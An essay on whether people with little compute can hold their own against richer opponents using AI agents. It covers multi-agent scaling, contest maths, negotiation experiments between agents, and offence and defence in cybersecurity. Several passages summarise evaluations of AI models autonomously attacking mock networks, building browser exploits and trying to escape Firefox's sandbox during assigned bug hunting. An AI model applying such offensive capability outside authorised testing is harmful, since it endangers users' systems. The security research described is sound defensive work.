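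Making agents different is often cheaper than adding more of them. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. In one test, eight agents debating primary-school maths problems got 75.4% right when they had the same instructions and 85.7% when they were assigned different personalities. The models were small, so stronger ones might gain less. But the result is encouraging for individuals, who might be able to afford two models from different companies but not a thousand copies of either.

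Even a team of agents with different roles may be unnecessary if they all run the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent played each role in turn and did about as well as the team with less compute, because it can keep shared material in memory that separate agents would each have to process again. A single agent can't as easily imitate a team of different models.

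The most thorough comparison of agent teams with single agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams and single agents were given the same total number of steps. The models went up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now well behind the best.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or studied operations. With a coordinator to combine their findings, the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, an improvement of 80.8%. Teams did worst on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, scoring 39% to 70% below a single agent. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to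 check the materials and a third to build the wall, though only the third agent's job was necessary.

Across all tasks, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than single agents. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task's problems, because there was less left to gain and coordination still took effort. The 45% figure is a rough guide at best, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results.

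These results are less discouraging for a large institution than they look. The study kept the total budget fixed, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone, but a rich landlord could give every member a full budget. The study also tested no more than four agents at a time, so it provides little evidence about teams of thousands. However, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that other researchers have also seen the gains level off or reverse as teams grow, which they blame on duplicated work, too little variety and coordination overhead.

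### A bigger budget or a better model

A better model might complete a task in one attempt, making it unnecessary to pay for more. Snell and colleagues compared a small model that used extra compute when answering with a model about 14 times as large that didn't, counting the compute for both training and running the models. On problems where the small model already had some success, it could outperform the large one. On the hardest problems, extra attempts and revisions helped very little, and a larger model was the better use of compute.

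A tenant doesn't pay to train either model, so the price of each attempt matters more to her. Brown and colleagues found that on the software bugs, five attempts per bug with a cheap open model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But when they gave a small and a large version of Llama the same total compute, the small one did better on maths word problems and the large one nearly always did better on competitive programming.

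The formula helps explain why. Suppose a better model solves a task half the time and costs ten times as much per attempt. Ten attempts with the cheaper model match it if the cheaper model's *p* is 6.7%. If *p* is higher, the cheaper model is the better buy, provided that something can identify the successful attempt. The better model's advantage grows quickly as *p* falls below 6.7%.

Problem 74 shows how large that advantage can become. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had a 1% chance of solving it with $300. It would then need 69 attempts, costing about $20,700, for an even chance of success. Astra solved it every time for $271 or less. The 1% is invented, and the true figure could be higher or zero. But if it is roughly right, someone with the newer model and a few hundred dollars could beat someone with the older model and several thousand.

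Small models that are coordinated well can sometimes make up for being individually weaker. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small models with a coordinator could outperform a much larger model on tasks that involved a lot of tool use. The biggest improvement came from letting the coordinator reason for longer. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), though, small agents kept up with large ones on simple search and coding tasks but fell well behind on complex ones.

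| Kind of task | What helps most | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for one good agent | Almost nothing further | Filling in a standard form |
| Hard but solvable, with a reliable check | More attempts | Fixing a bug that has good tests |
| Hard, with no reliable check | A better model or better information | Estimating a market rent |
| Divides into separate parts | A team with different assignments | Researching a company |
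| Each step depends on the last | One strong agent that can reason for longer | Planning a sequence of moves |
| Beyond the model's ability | A better model | Most of the 68 conjectures for the older models, perhaps |

A large institution can often afford both a better model and a bigger budget. The budget should give it some advantage over one good agent on large jobs that are easy to split up, and the clearest advantage in the second row. In the other rows, a person with access to the same model should be able to get most of the benefit for a modest sum.

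An application to the English rent tribunal belongs mostly in the third row. The tribunal will judge the argument, but a tenant can't submit a hundred applications and keep the one that wins. Her agent has to choose the best draft beforehand, with no test as reliable as Lean, and the landlord's agents must do the same. A landlord that appears before the tribunal hundreds of times could use the results to train a model that predicts which arguments will succeed. But the tribunal publishes its decisions, so a tenants' charity could train one too.

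## When the outcome depends on having more than the opponent

Someone who sends an agent to bid for a flat at auction has to outbid everyone else, so a better agent helps only until the other bidders get one too. By contrast, a person asking whether two medicines are safe to take together just needs a correct answer, and it doesn't matter to them that a hospital has a better agent.

The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about this second kind of need in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional goods". The value of a positional good to one person depends on how much of it other people have. A degree helps someone get a job partly by putting them ahead of applicants without one, so as more people get degrees, employers ask for higher ones. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

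A rent dispute calls for both absolute and positional capability. If the tenant's agent spots a wrong date on the notice, it has done its job, however many agents the landlord runs. But if it argues that the flat is worth £1,540 a month while the landlord's agent argues for £1,600, the result depends partly on which of them argues better. Without an opponent, extra compute usually stops being useful once the agent has found a good answer, but in a contest the useful amount depends on how much the other side uses.

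### Tullock's contest function

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple formula for contests in which each side spends resources to win. If one side puts in *x* and the other puts in *y*, then

first side's chance of winning = *x*^*r* ÷ (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

The exponent *r* determines how strongly resources affect the outcome. If *r* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever resources it uses. If *r* is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources used. If *r* is very large, the side that uses slightly more nearly always wins.

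If a landlord has 1,000 times as much compute as a tenant, the tenant wins about 0.1% of the time when *r* = 1 and about 33% of the time when *r* = 0.1. We can therefore infer very little from the size of the gap without an estimate of *r*.

Only the ratio of *x* to *y* affects the result, so multiplying both sides' compute by the same factor changes nothing. Cheaper compute therefore doesn't improve the tenant's chance if both sides keep the same budgets.

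Adding the same amount to both sides does help the tenant. If the tenant has 1 unit and the landlord has 1,000, giving each another 100 cuts the ratio from 1,000 to about 11. With *r* = 1, the tenant's chance rises from 0.1% to 8.4%. Giving the extra 100 only to the tenant would raise it slightly more, to 9.2%.

### Diminishing returns are already in the formula

The case for giving everyone an agent relied partly on diminishing returns, since a landlord's thousandth unit of compute should achieve less than the first. Chess ratings show why diminishing returns aren't enough.

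The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one (with a draw counting as half a win). In general,

stronger side's odds = 10^(rating gap ÷ 400)

Now suppose that every doubling of compute adds *g* points. This is a strongly diminishing return, because going from 1,000 units to 2,000 adds no more than going from one to two. The rating gap is *g* times the number of doublings between the two sides, or *g* × log₂(*x* ÷ *y*). Putting that into the odds gives

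stronger side's odds = (*x* ÷ *y*)^(*g* ÷ 120)

which is Tullock's formula with *r* = *g* ÷ 120. (The 120 is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 2.) If *g* is 60, then *r* is 0.5. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, or 600 points, and leaves the weaker side with a chance of about 3%.

Each extra point costs more than the last for both the landlord and the tenant, and the tenant would have to buy all the same points to catch up.

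The earlier example, in which each doubling added one percentage point to the landlord's chance, amounts to assuming that *g* is about 7. Diminishing returns protect the tenant only if *g* is about that small.

| Points per doubling (*g*) | *r* | Weaker side's chance at 2 to 1 | At 10 to 1 | At 1,000 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.06 | 49% | 47% | 40% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 48% | 44% | 33% |
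| 60 | 0.5 | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| 120 | 1 | 33% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 1.25 | 30% | 5% | 0.02% |

All of this assumes that skill grows with the logarithm of compute. If skill stops growing at some level, cheaper compute eventually brings both sides to that level and closes the gap. If skill grew in direct proportion to compute, cheaper compute would hurt the weaker side, because doubling both sides' compute would double the rating gap.

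### Measured values of *g*

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured *g* for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 models of different sizes with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself, and had them play each other. Over the range where more compute helped, ten times as much training compute added 500 Elo points, or about 150 per doubling. That makes *r* about 1.25, so a side with a thousandth of its opponent's compute would win roughly one game in 5,600.

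Jones also gives a rounder figure, saying that a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the time, which matches *r* = 1. He points out that the same is true of a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. The highest number is equally likely to be any of the *x* + *y* draws, so the player with *x* draws wins with probability *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*). Perhaps playing Hex amounts to picking the best strategy from a pool whose size depends on compute, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

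Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings also rose with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago. They point out that playing strength must then grow as a power of compute, which is the relationship in Tullock's formula. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of rating points in Hex across board sizes.

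These results are mostly about training compute, but a tenant and a landlord who use the same hosted model would differ in inference compute. Jones has some evidence on this too, because he varied how many positions his models could examine before each move, from 1 to 512. Ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search. Together with the 500 points, that implies about 130 points per doubling of search, although each model's rating eventually levelled off as search grew.

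In Hex, giving the same model more time to think was nearly as effective as training a better one, but we can't assume the same for a rent dispute. Kulveit wanted a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the deals people can reach. A value of *g* for negotiation would be a large part of that theory, but nobody seems to have measured one.

### What each side would choose to spend

A landlord that can afford 1,000 times as much compute as a tenant has little reason to use all of it on one case. Suppose a dispute follows Tullock's formula, and each side spends whatever maximises its expected winnings minus its costs. For values of *r* up to 1, the two sides then spend in proportion to what they stand to gain:

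landlord's spending ÷ tenant's spending = landlord's stake ÷ tenant's stake

In a £720 dispute with *r* = 0.5, each side would spend £90 and have an even chance of winning, so the landlord's larger budget would make no difference.

The result changes if the landlord can reuse one file of evidence for all 4,000 flats, because its stake is then 4,000 times the tenant's. The landlord would spend about £22,000 and the tenant about £5.50, and the tenant's chance would fall to 1.6%. If the 4,000 tenants also shared a single file, the stakes would be equal again.

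This calculation assumes both sides can afford what they want to spend. That seems reasonable at £90, but not in a contest over a patent or a market, where the amounts could easily exceed an individual's savings.

### Agents that bargain over a price

Both sides usually gain something from a sale, unlike a lawsuit, where one side may win everything. If a buyer would pay up to $22,000 for a car and the seller would accept $18,000, any price in between leaves them both better off, and they are bargaining over how to divide the $4,000 difference, which economists call the surplus. A weak agent might get a smaller part of the surplus or fail to make a deal at all.

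In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and both knew the retail price. The researchers then compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, their strong agent, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of the copies.

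Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more. That difference matters because the discounts were small. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled on an average discount of about 6%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3%, so the weaker buyer lost about half of the possible savings.

Sellers with a weaker model received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case. The paper calls this lost profit, but the figures are for the price, so the loss of profit could be much larger. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the usual price, a 9.5% price cut removes nearly half the profit.

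Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of one model family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models generally got better prices in both roles. The researchers worry about people whose small on-device models bargain with merchants' large cloud models. The tenant with Muse Glimmer on her own computer could be in that position, though her model is far better than the small ones tested. Even the strongest models in the experiment are now well out of date.

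### People who didn't notice

No real users took part in that experiment, so it can't show whether people notice when their agent does badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) can, at least for a small and unusual group. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each had $100 to spend and let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. An agent first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, then traded without checking back.

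Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one run, in which everyone had Opus, led to real exchanges. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so these differences are about 13% and 12%. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and for $65 when Opus was.

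The participants then rated the deals without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. In the sample of 28 people, 61% preferred what Opus got them. If that were the true share, a survey of this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference more than four times in five. The participants were also trading cheap items with colleagues, and they might have looked more carefully at the price of a car.

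If people can't tell that they have a weaker agent, competition between agent providers won't help them much, because they won't know to switch. They will also find it harder to follow Kapoor and colleagues' suggestion of dealing only with equally capable agents, since somebody would have to disclose which model each side was using. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the experiment with nine models, says in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that he wouldn't trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase and that firms should be more open about their use of AI.

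### Instructions can matter as much as the model

Sharp and colleagues suggest that an aggressive disposition can help an agent negotiate. In Anthropic's market, aggressive instructions made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in the first place.

Other researchers have found that instructions matter a lot. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write instructions for both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that grew with the surplus their agents won.

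All the participants had the same goal, but their results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality. In slides about the work, Imas writes that better models made "not much of a difference", though he gives no figures.

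*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) also reports that prompts matter, based on more than 180,000 negotiations in an international competition where people designed prompts for negotiating agents. It isn't obvious why Anthropic's result was different, but it may be because its participants gave a few preferences in a ten-minute interview, whereas people in the other two studies could write and refine a whole strategy.

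This is fairly encouraging for someone who can't afford much compute. A good set of instructions costs almost nothing to copy, so a consumer group could write one for everybody. But a large company would probably still have better instructions, because it can have specialists write them and can test them on thousands of real customers.

### A stronger model or more compute for the same one

All the losses in the two price experiments came from differences between models. A landlord that runs more copies of the tenant's model, or lets it think for longer, might gain much less.

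*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, a set of 9,840 negotiations between agents acting as a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. The buyer had private information about demand, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The experiment tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

Stronger models reached more valuable agreements, but they didn't reliably get the larger share. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger buyer did slightly better, with GPT-5.2 getting 37.9% of the surplus and GPT-5-mini getting 35.2% against the same GPT-5.2 seller. Between companies, capability could be a poor guide to a model's share. Alibaba's best Qwen model was very capable but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to another company's model. Someone who pays for the highest-ranked model could therefore end up with a worse negotiator.

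Liang and Xu also varied how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did. More reasoning changed how quickly the agents agreed, but not how they split the surplus. This is only weak evidence that a compute gap doesn't matter. If both sides reasoned for longer, the ratio of their compute stayed the same, so Tullock's formula would also predict no change in the split.

Today's agents may also be bad at using what they could learn from extra thinking. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this accurately and early on, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreement more than how much each side valued its terms. A landlord that spent heavily on working out what each tenant would accept might gain little if its agents negotiated like these. Better training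 could change that, perhaps suddenly.

### What limits the loss

The buyer of the Toyota could pay a dealer $22,000 instead. However good the seller's agent is, it can't get more than that from a buyer who knows about the dealer and sticks to the limit. Compared with an even split at $20,000, a weak agent can cost the buyer at most $2,000. If the buyer finds another seller who will take $20,500, that maximum falls to $500.

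Searching for a better alternative may therefore help a buyer more than arguing skilfully with the first seller, and it takes little compute. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that contacts several car dealers. If the sellers really do compete, the buyer has less need for a stronger agent.

Sellers can try to prevent this by restricting agents' access to their websites, and an agent that can't see other sellers' prices is weaker even with unlimited compute. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes how websites block users' agents or degrade their access, often secretly, and how companies such as Amazon ban automated access in their terms of service. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, the court's preliminary ruling pointed towards requiring agents to have the website's permission as well as the user's.

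The tenant's alternatives are worse than the car buyer's because moving house is expensive, but she can also go to the tribunal. Suppose her agent expects the tribunal to set a monthly rent of £1,540. The £47 fee adds about £4 a month over a year, so the agent can refuse anything above about £1,544, no matter how well the landlord's agent negotiates. She doesn't need to out-argue anyone to hold that limit, but she does need a reasonable forecast of the tribunal's decision.

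An agent also has to stay within its user's price limit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, one small model agreed to a price above the buyer's budget about 12% of the time. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with none for the best models. An ordinary program can compare a price with a limit using very little computation, so a bank or an app could block these deals whatever model the user has.

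Fixed prices remove the contest over individual deals. A supermarket that charges everyone the price on the label charges a shopper with a thousand agents the same as a shopper with none. It can still use a lot of compute to choose that price, but as long as everyone is charged the same price, it can't single out the shoppers who would pay more and charge them more.

In other contests, good play guarantees at least a draw. Anyone who knows how to play noughts and crosses can avoid losing to a supercomputer. Hex can't end in a draw, but a perfect player who goes first always wins, so two perfect players who take turns going first will each win half the games. Jones could train a perfect player for a 9×9 board in under three hours on a single gaming card, and an opponent with a million times more compute could only match it.

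The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that continued beyond the boards tested, the same card would need about six days for an 11×11 board and ten months for 13×13. A thousand cards that shared the work perfectly could finish the 13×13 board in about seven hours. Someone with one card could therefore catch up with an opponent who had a thousand within a week on the 11×11 board, but would be at a disadvantage for most of a year on 13×13.

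## Whether defence costs less than attack

Both players in a game of Hex are trying to do the same thing, so compute helps each about equally. Many conflicts are less symmetrical. Breaking into a bank account and keeping a thief out of it are different tasks, and they can require very different amounts of compute. If keeping the thief out requires little enough, the owner doesn't need as much compute as the thief has.

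### The cost ratio

Scholars of war have a measure for this. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The same idea works for other kinds of attack:

cost ratio = cost of the cheapest attack that succeeds ÷ defender's spending

If it takes $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3. That is enough against an attacker with the same budget, but a person with $240 a year would need a ratio of about 4.2 million to hold off a company that spent $1 billion on her alone. Few companies would, because an attack also has to be worth its cost. So the defence holds when

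defender's spending × cost ratio > the smaller of the attacker's budget and the attacker's gain

In a £720 rent dispute, a tenant who spends £47 on her defence needs attack to cost only 16 times as much as defence. Overcoming her defence would then cost the landlord £752, which is more than the amount in dispute, however rich the landlord is. A huge budget becomes dangerous when the amount at stake is large, or when one attack works on many people at once.

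### When both sides spend more

In Tullock's formula, multiplying both sides' resources by the same factor leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that attack and defence often don't follow this rule. It gives the hypothetical example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first.

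Their model of cyberattacks has a similar shape. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender finds *D* and fixes them, and neither can find more than *N*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, attacker with equal effort | With 10 times the effort | With 1,000 times the effort |
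| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 99 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacker and defender search equally hard, more searching at first helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each has found half the flaws, further searching helps the defender. A thousandfold lead in search effort helps the attacker greatly while the defender has found few flaws, but this advantage disappears once the defender has found them all.

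The catch is that an attacker may need only one flaw, so finding 90 out of 100 could still leave the defender in trouble. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that fixes take effect at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe did check what happens if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if both used the same AI model, and this favours the defender. (On a single task, the same similarity made extra copies of a model less useful.)

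Garfinkel and Dafoe also give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full protection at any one point has to stop attacks there. The defender has to be able to reach full protection everywhere. Below that level of spending, there have to be gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, an attack has to achieve something if there is even one gap, and nothing if there are none. They think missile defence probably doesn't meet all four conditions.

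### Choosing technologies that favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants developers to make defence cheaper relative to attack. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he called this "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism. CryptoSlate quotes him as saying that the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy and "differential", which means speeding up some technologies while being careful with others. Decentralisation is included because spreading power out prevents anyone from becoming strong enough to threaten everyone else, according to P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism*.

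This is more selective than Zuckerberg's plan to give everybody the same general-purpose AI, because Buterin would first ask whom a technology helps. That is easy to answer for a vaccine or a better lock, but much harder for an AI model that finds flaws in software, because attackers and defenders would use it for the same job.

### Outspending the attacker

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks. In one test, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a mock company network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress as they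 approached that limit.

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concludes from these results that if more tokens keep finding more flaws, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will. He compares this to proof of work, the system in which cryptocurrency miners compete to do the most computation. Cheaper tokens wouldn't help the defender, because attackers would get them too and would still spend up to what a break-in is worth.

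Breunig put the price of each Mythos attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens, which is probably much too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later put a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. Mythos may well cost several times as much per token as Opus, but Breunig's figure would make it 147 times as much, which seems unlikely. A lower price means many more people could afford to attack, though it doesn't refute his argument.

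Success rates have also risen since April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts and a second test, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first test in 3 of 10. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that by July four publicly released closed models had finished the first test, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. The open-weight Kimi K3 had finished it in 1 of 10.

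These networks were easier targets than a careful company's would be. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. So a good defence could still hold against one of the strongest models, at least with the budget and set-up Irregular used.

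### Running out of flaws

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that defenders can win outright. Attackers used to have the advantage, it says, because a skilled person could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed, and no company could afford to examine all of its code that carefully. Mozilla says AI can now find every kind of flaw that people can, which makes the careful search cheap for defenders. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

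Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one Firefox release, and Mythos Preview led to 271 two versions later. Techzine's *Mozilla* reports that 180 of those 271 flaws were serious, and that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

But a rising number of fixes doesn't show that few flaws are left. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) described another 81, found after Mozilla had been searching with leading models for about nine months. Firefox may be running out of flaws, or a better model may be able to find ones that earlier models couldn't. In the second case, *N* in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula grows with each new model. *N* also grows when programmers add code. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-assisted development could produce software too complex for people to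 understand, with flaws appearing as fast as anyone can find them.

Some defences don't require finding each flaw. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) describes how the AI repeatedly tried to escape Firefox's sandbox, the part of the browser that confines a web page, by a method that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. Mozilla had since changed the browser's design, and the change blocked every attempt. That is a much better cost ratio for the defender than Breunig's, since Mozilla paid for the change once and it works equally well however many attempts are made.

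### The days before an update arrives

A security fix protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers by showing them the flaw it repairs. The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested how serious this risk is with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, and the article puts the cost at about $1,000. The model failed on Chrome, even though Epoch AI spent around $100,000.

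If their makers spent similar amounts on defence, two free browsers that do the same job had cost ratios that differed by a factor of at least 100. A stronger model might still succeed against Chrome. Switching browsers would have protected a person from this attack more than buying any amount of compute.

Mozilla has been shortening the delay. It now releases updates weekly and plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times, according to Antipov (2026) in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. An attacker usually needs a flaw in at least two layers, so a single batch of fixes would reveal only part of an attack. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, had already agreed with Mozilla that AI favours defenders, provided they can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

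### Who pays for the fixes

Defence can cost each person very little when many people share it. Suppose a company spends $1 million searching a browser for flaws, and 100 million people use that browser. The search costs one cent per user, but an attacker who wants to break into any one of their computers through it has to find a flaw that the search missed.

It also means that the individual's own compute hardly matters. In Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example, people use their own superintelligences to find and fix weaknesses, but a tenant can't issue a new version of Firefox. Her agent mainly needs to install the update, which a ten-year-old laptop can do. It could also check her settings, since updates don't correct a badly configured account. Even experts need this kind of check. AISI used AI models to examine its own research platform for two weeks and found a mistake that would have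 let an attacker impersonate other users.

She is more exposed if she uses software that nobody else uses. Breunig thinks widely shared open-source code will be safer than code that people have an AI write for them, because large companies that rely on the shared code will pay to secure it. He admits that popular code is also a more valuable target.

Fixing the bugs takes vendors a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code for Mozilla's fixes. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has heard from executives at other large companies who expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months. Holley worries about open-source projects maintained by a few volunteers, because many of them lack both access to the best models and time to deal with what those models find.

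False alarms make this worse. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that anyone can easily ask an AI to find a "problem" in some code, while a maintainer has to spend time working out that the report is wrong. Mozilla solved this for its own searches by having the AI prove each flaw with a test, and it has seen fewer than 15 false reports. Volunteer maintainers who receive many reports from strangers can't make them do the same.

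### Attacks on people

Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password or money, for future research. Phishing seems to fail at least two of their four conditions. The possible lies are unlimited, so nobody can protect against all of them. And full protection at one point doesn't reliably stop the attack there, because a person who knows a trick can still fall for it when tired or frightened. So there is little reason to expect defence against phishing to catch up as both sides spend more.

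A shared defence doesn't last either. If a bank warns its customers about a fake message, the criminal's agents can rewrite the message for pennies, with a different version for each customer.

A personal agent that screens messages might still help a lot, because ordinary fraud has to make a profit. Suppose a tailored approach takes 12 minutes of an agent's time, which costs $1 at $5 an hour. If one person in 1,000 falls for it and loses $3,000, the criminal spends $1,000 per victim and makes $2,000. If screening agents cut the success rate to one in 10,000, he spends $10,000 to steal $3,000. The fraud would then be unprofitable, even though the agents missed a tenth of the attempts that used to succeed.

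The criminal can respond by getting a copy of the same screening agent and trying messages on it until one passes. Each attempt is then easy to check, and a large compute budget helps most with tasks of this kind. The provider could make this harder by changing the agent often or limiting how many messages one account can test. An agent could also follow rules that no message can override, such as waiting a day before any large payment to a stranger. But a criminal can justify spending far more to attack someone with $1 million in savings than someone with $3,000.

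Lawful persuasion is harder to screen. A tenant may want to hear her landlord's reasons for a rent increase, or a political party's case for her vote, so her agent can't simply block these messages, but it could tell her what they leave out. An experimenter could test whether this defence needs little compute by keeping the agent small, giving the persuader more and more compute, and checking whether the agent's advice still changed people's decisions. If the advice stopped having an effect as the persuader's compute grew, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuasion would be little reassurance.

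People have even fewer ways to defend themselves against surveillance. At $5 an agent-hour, spending an hour studying each of the UK's roughly 69 million residents would cost $345 million, which a government could afford. A resident could post less online, but her bank, phone company and council would still have their records, and her agent couldn't delete them however much compute it had. Her best protection is a law that limits who may look at those records.

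### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a random number. If it is *n* bits long, there are 2^*n* possible keys, and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try half of them on average:

average number of guesses = 2^(*n* − 1)

Finding a 128-bit key, a common length, takes about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents can perform about 4 × 10^22 operations a second. Testing a key takes many operations, but even if it took only one, they would need about 136 million years to read a single message that a phone can encrypt in a fraction of a second.

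Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for the user. Ten extra bits cancel a thousandfold advantage in compute, and 22 cancel the advantage of the company with 4.2 million times as much to spend as an individual.

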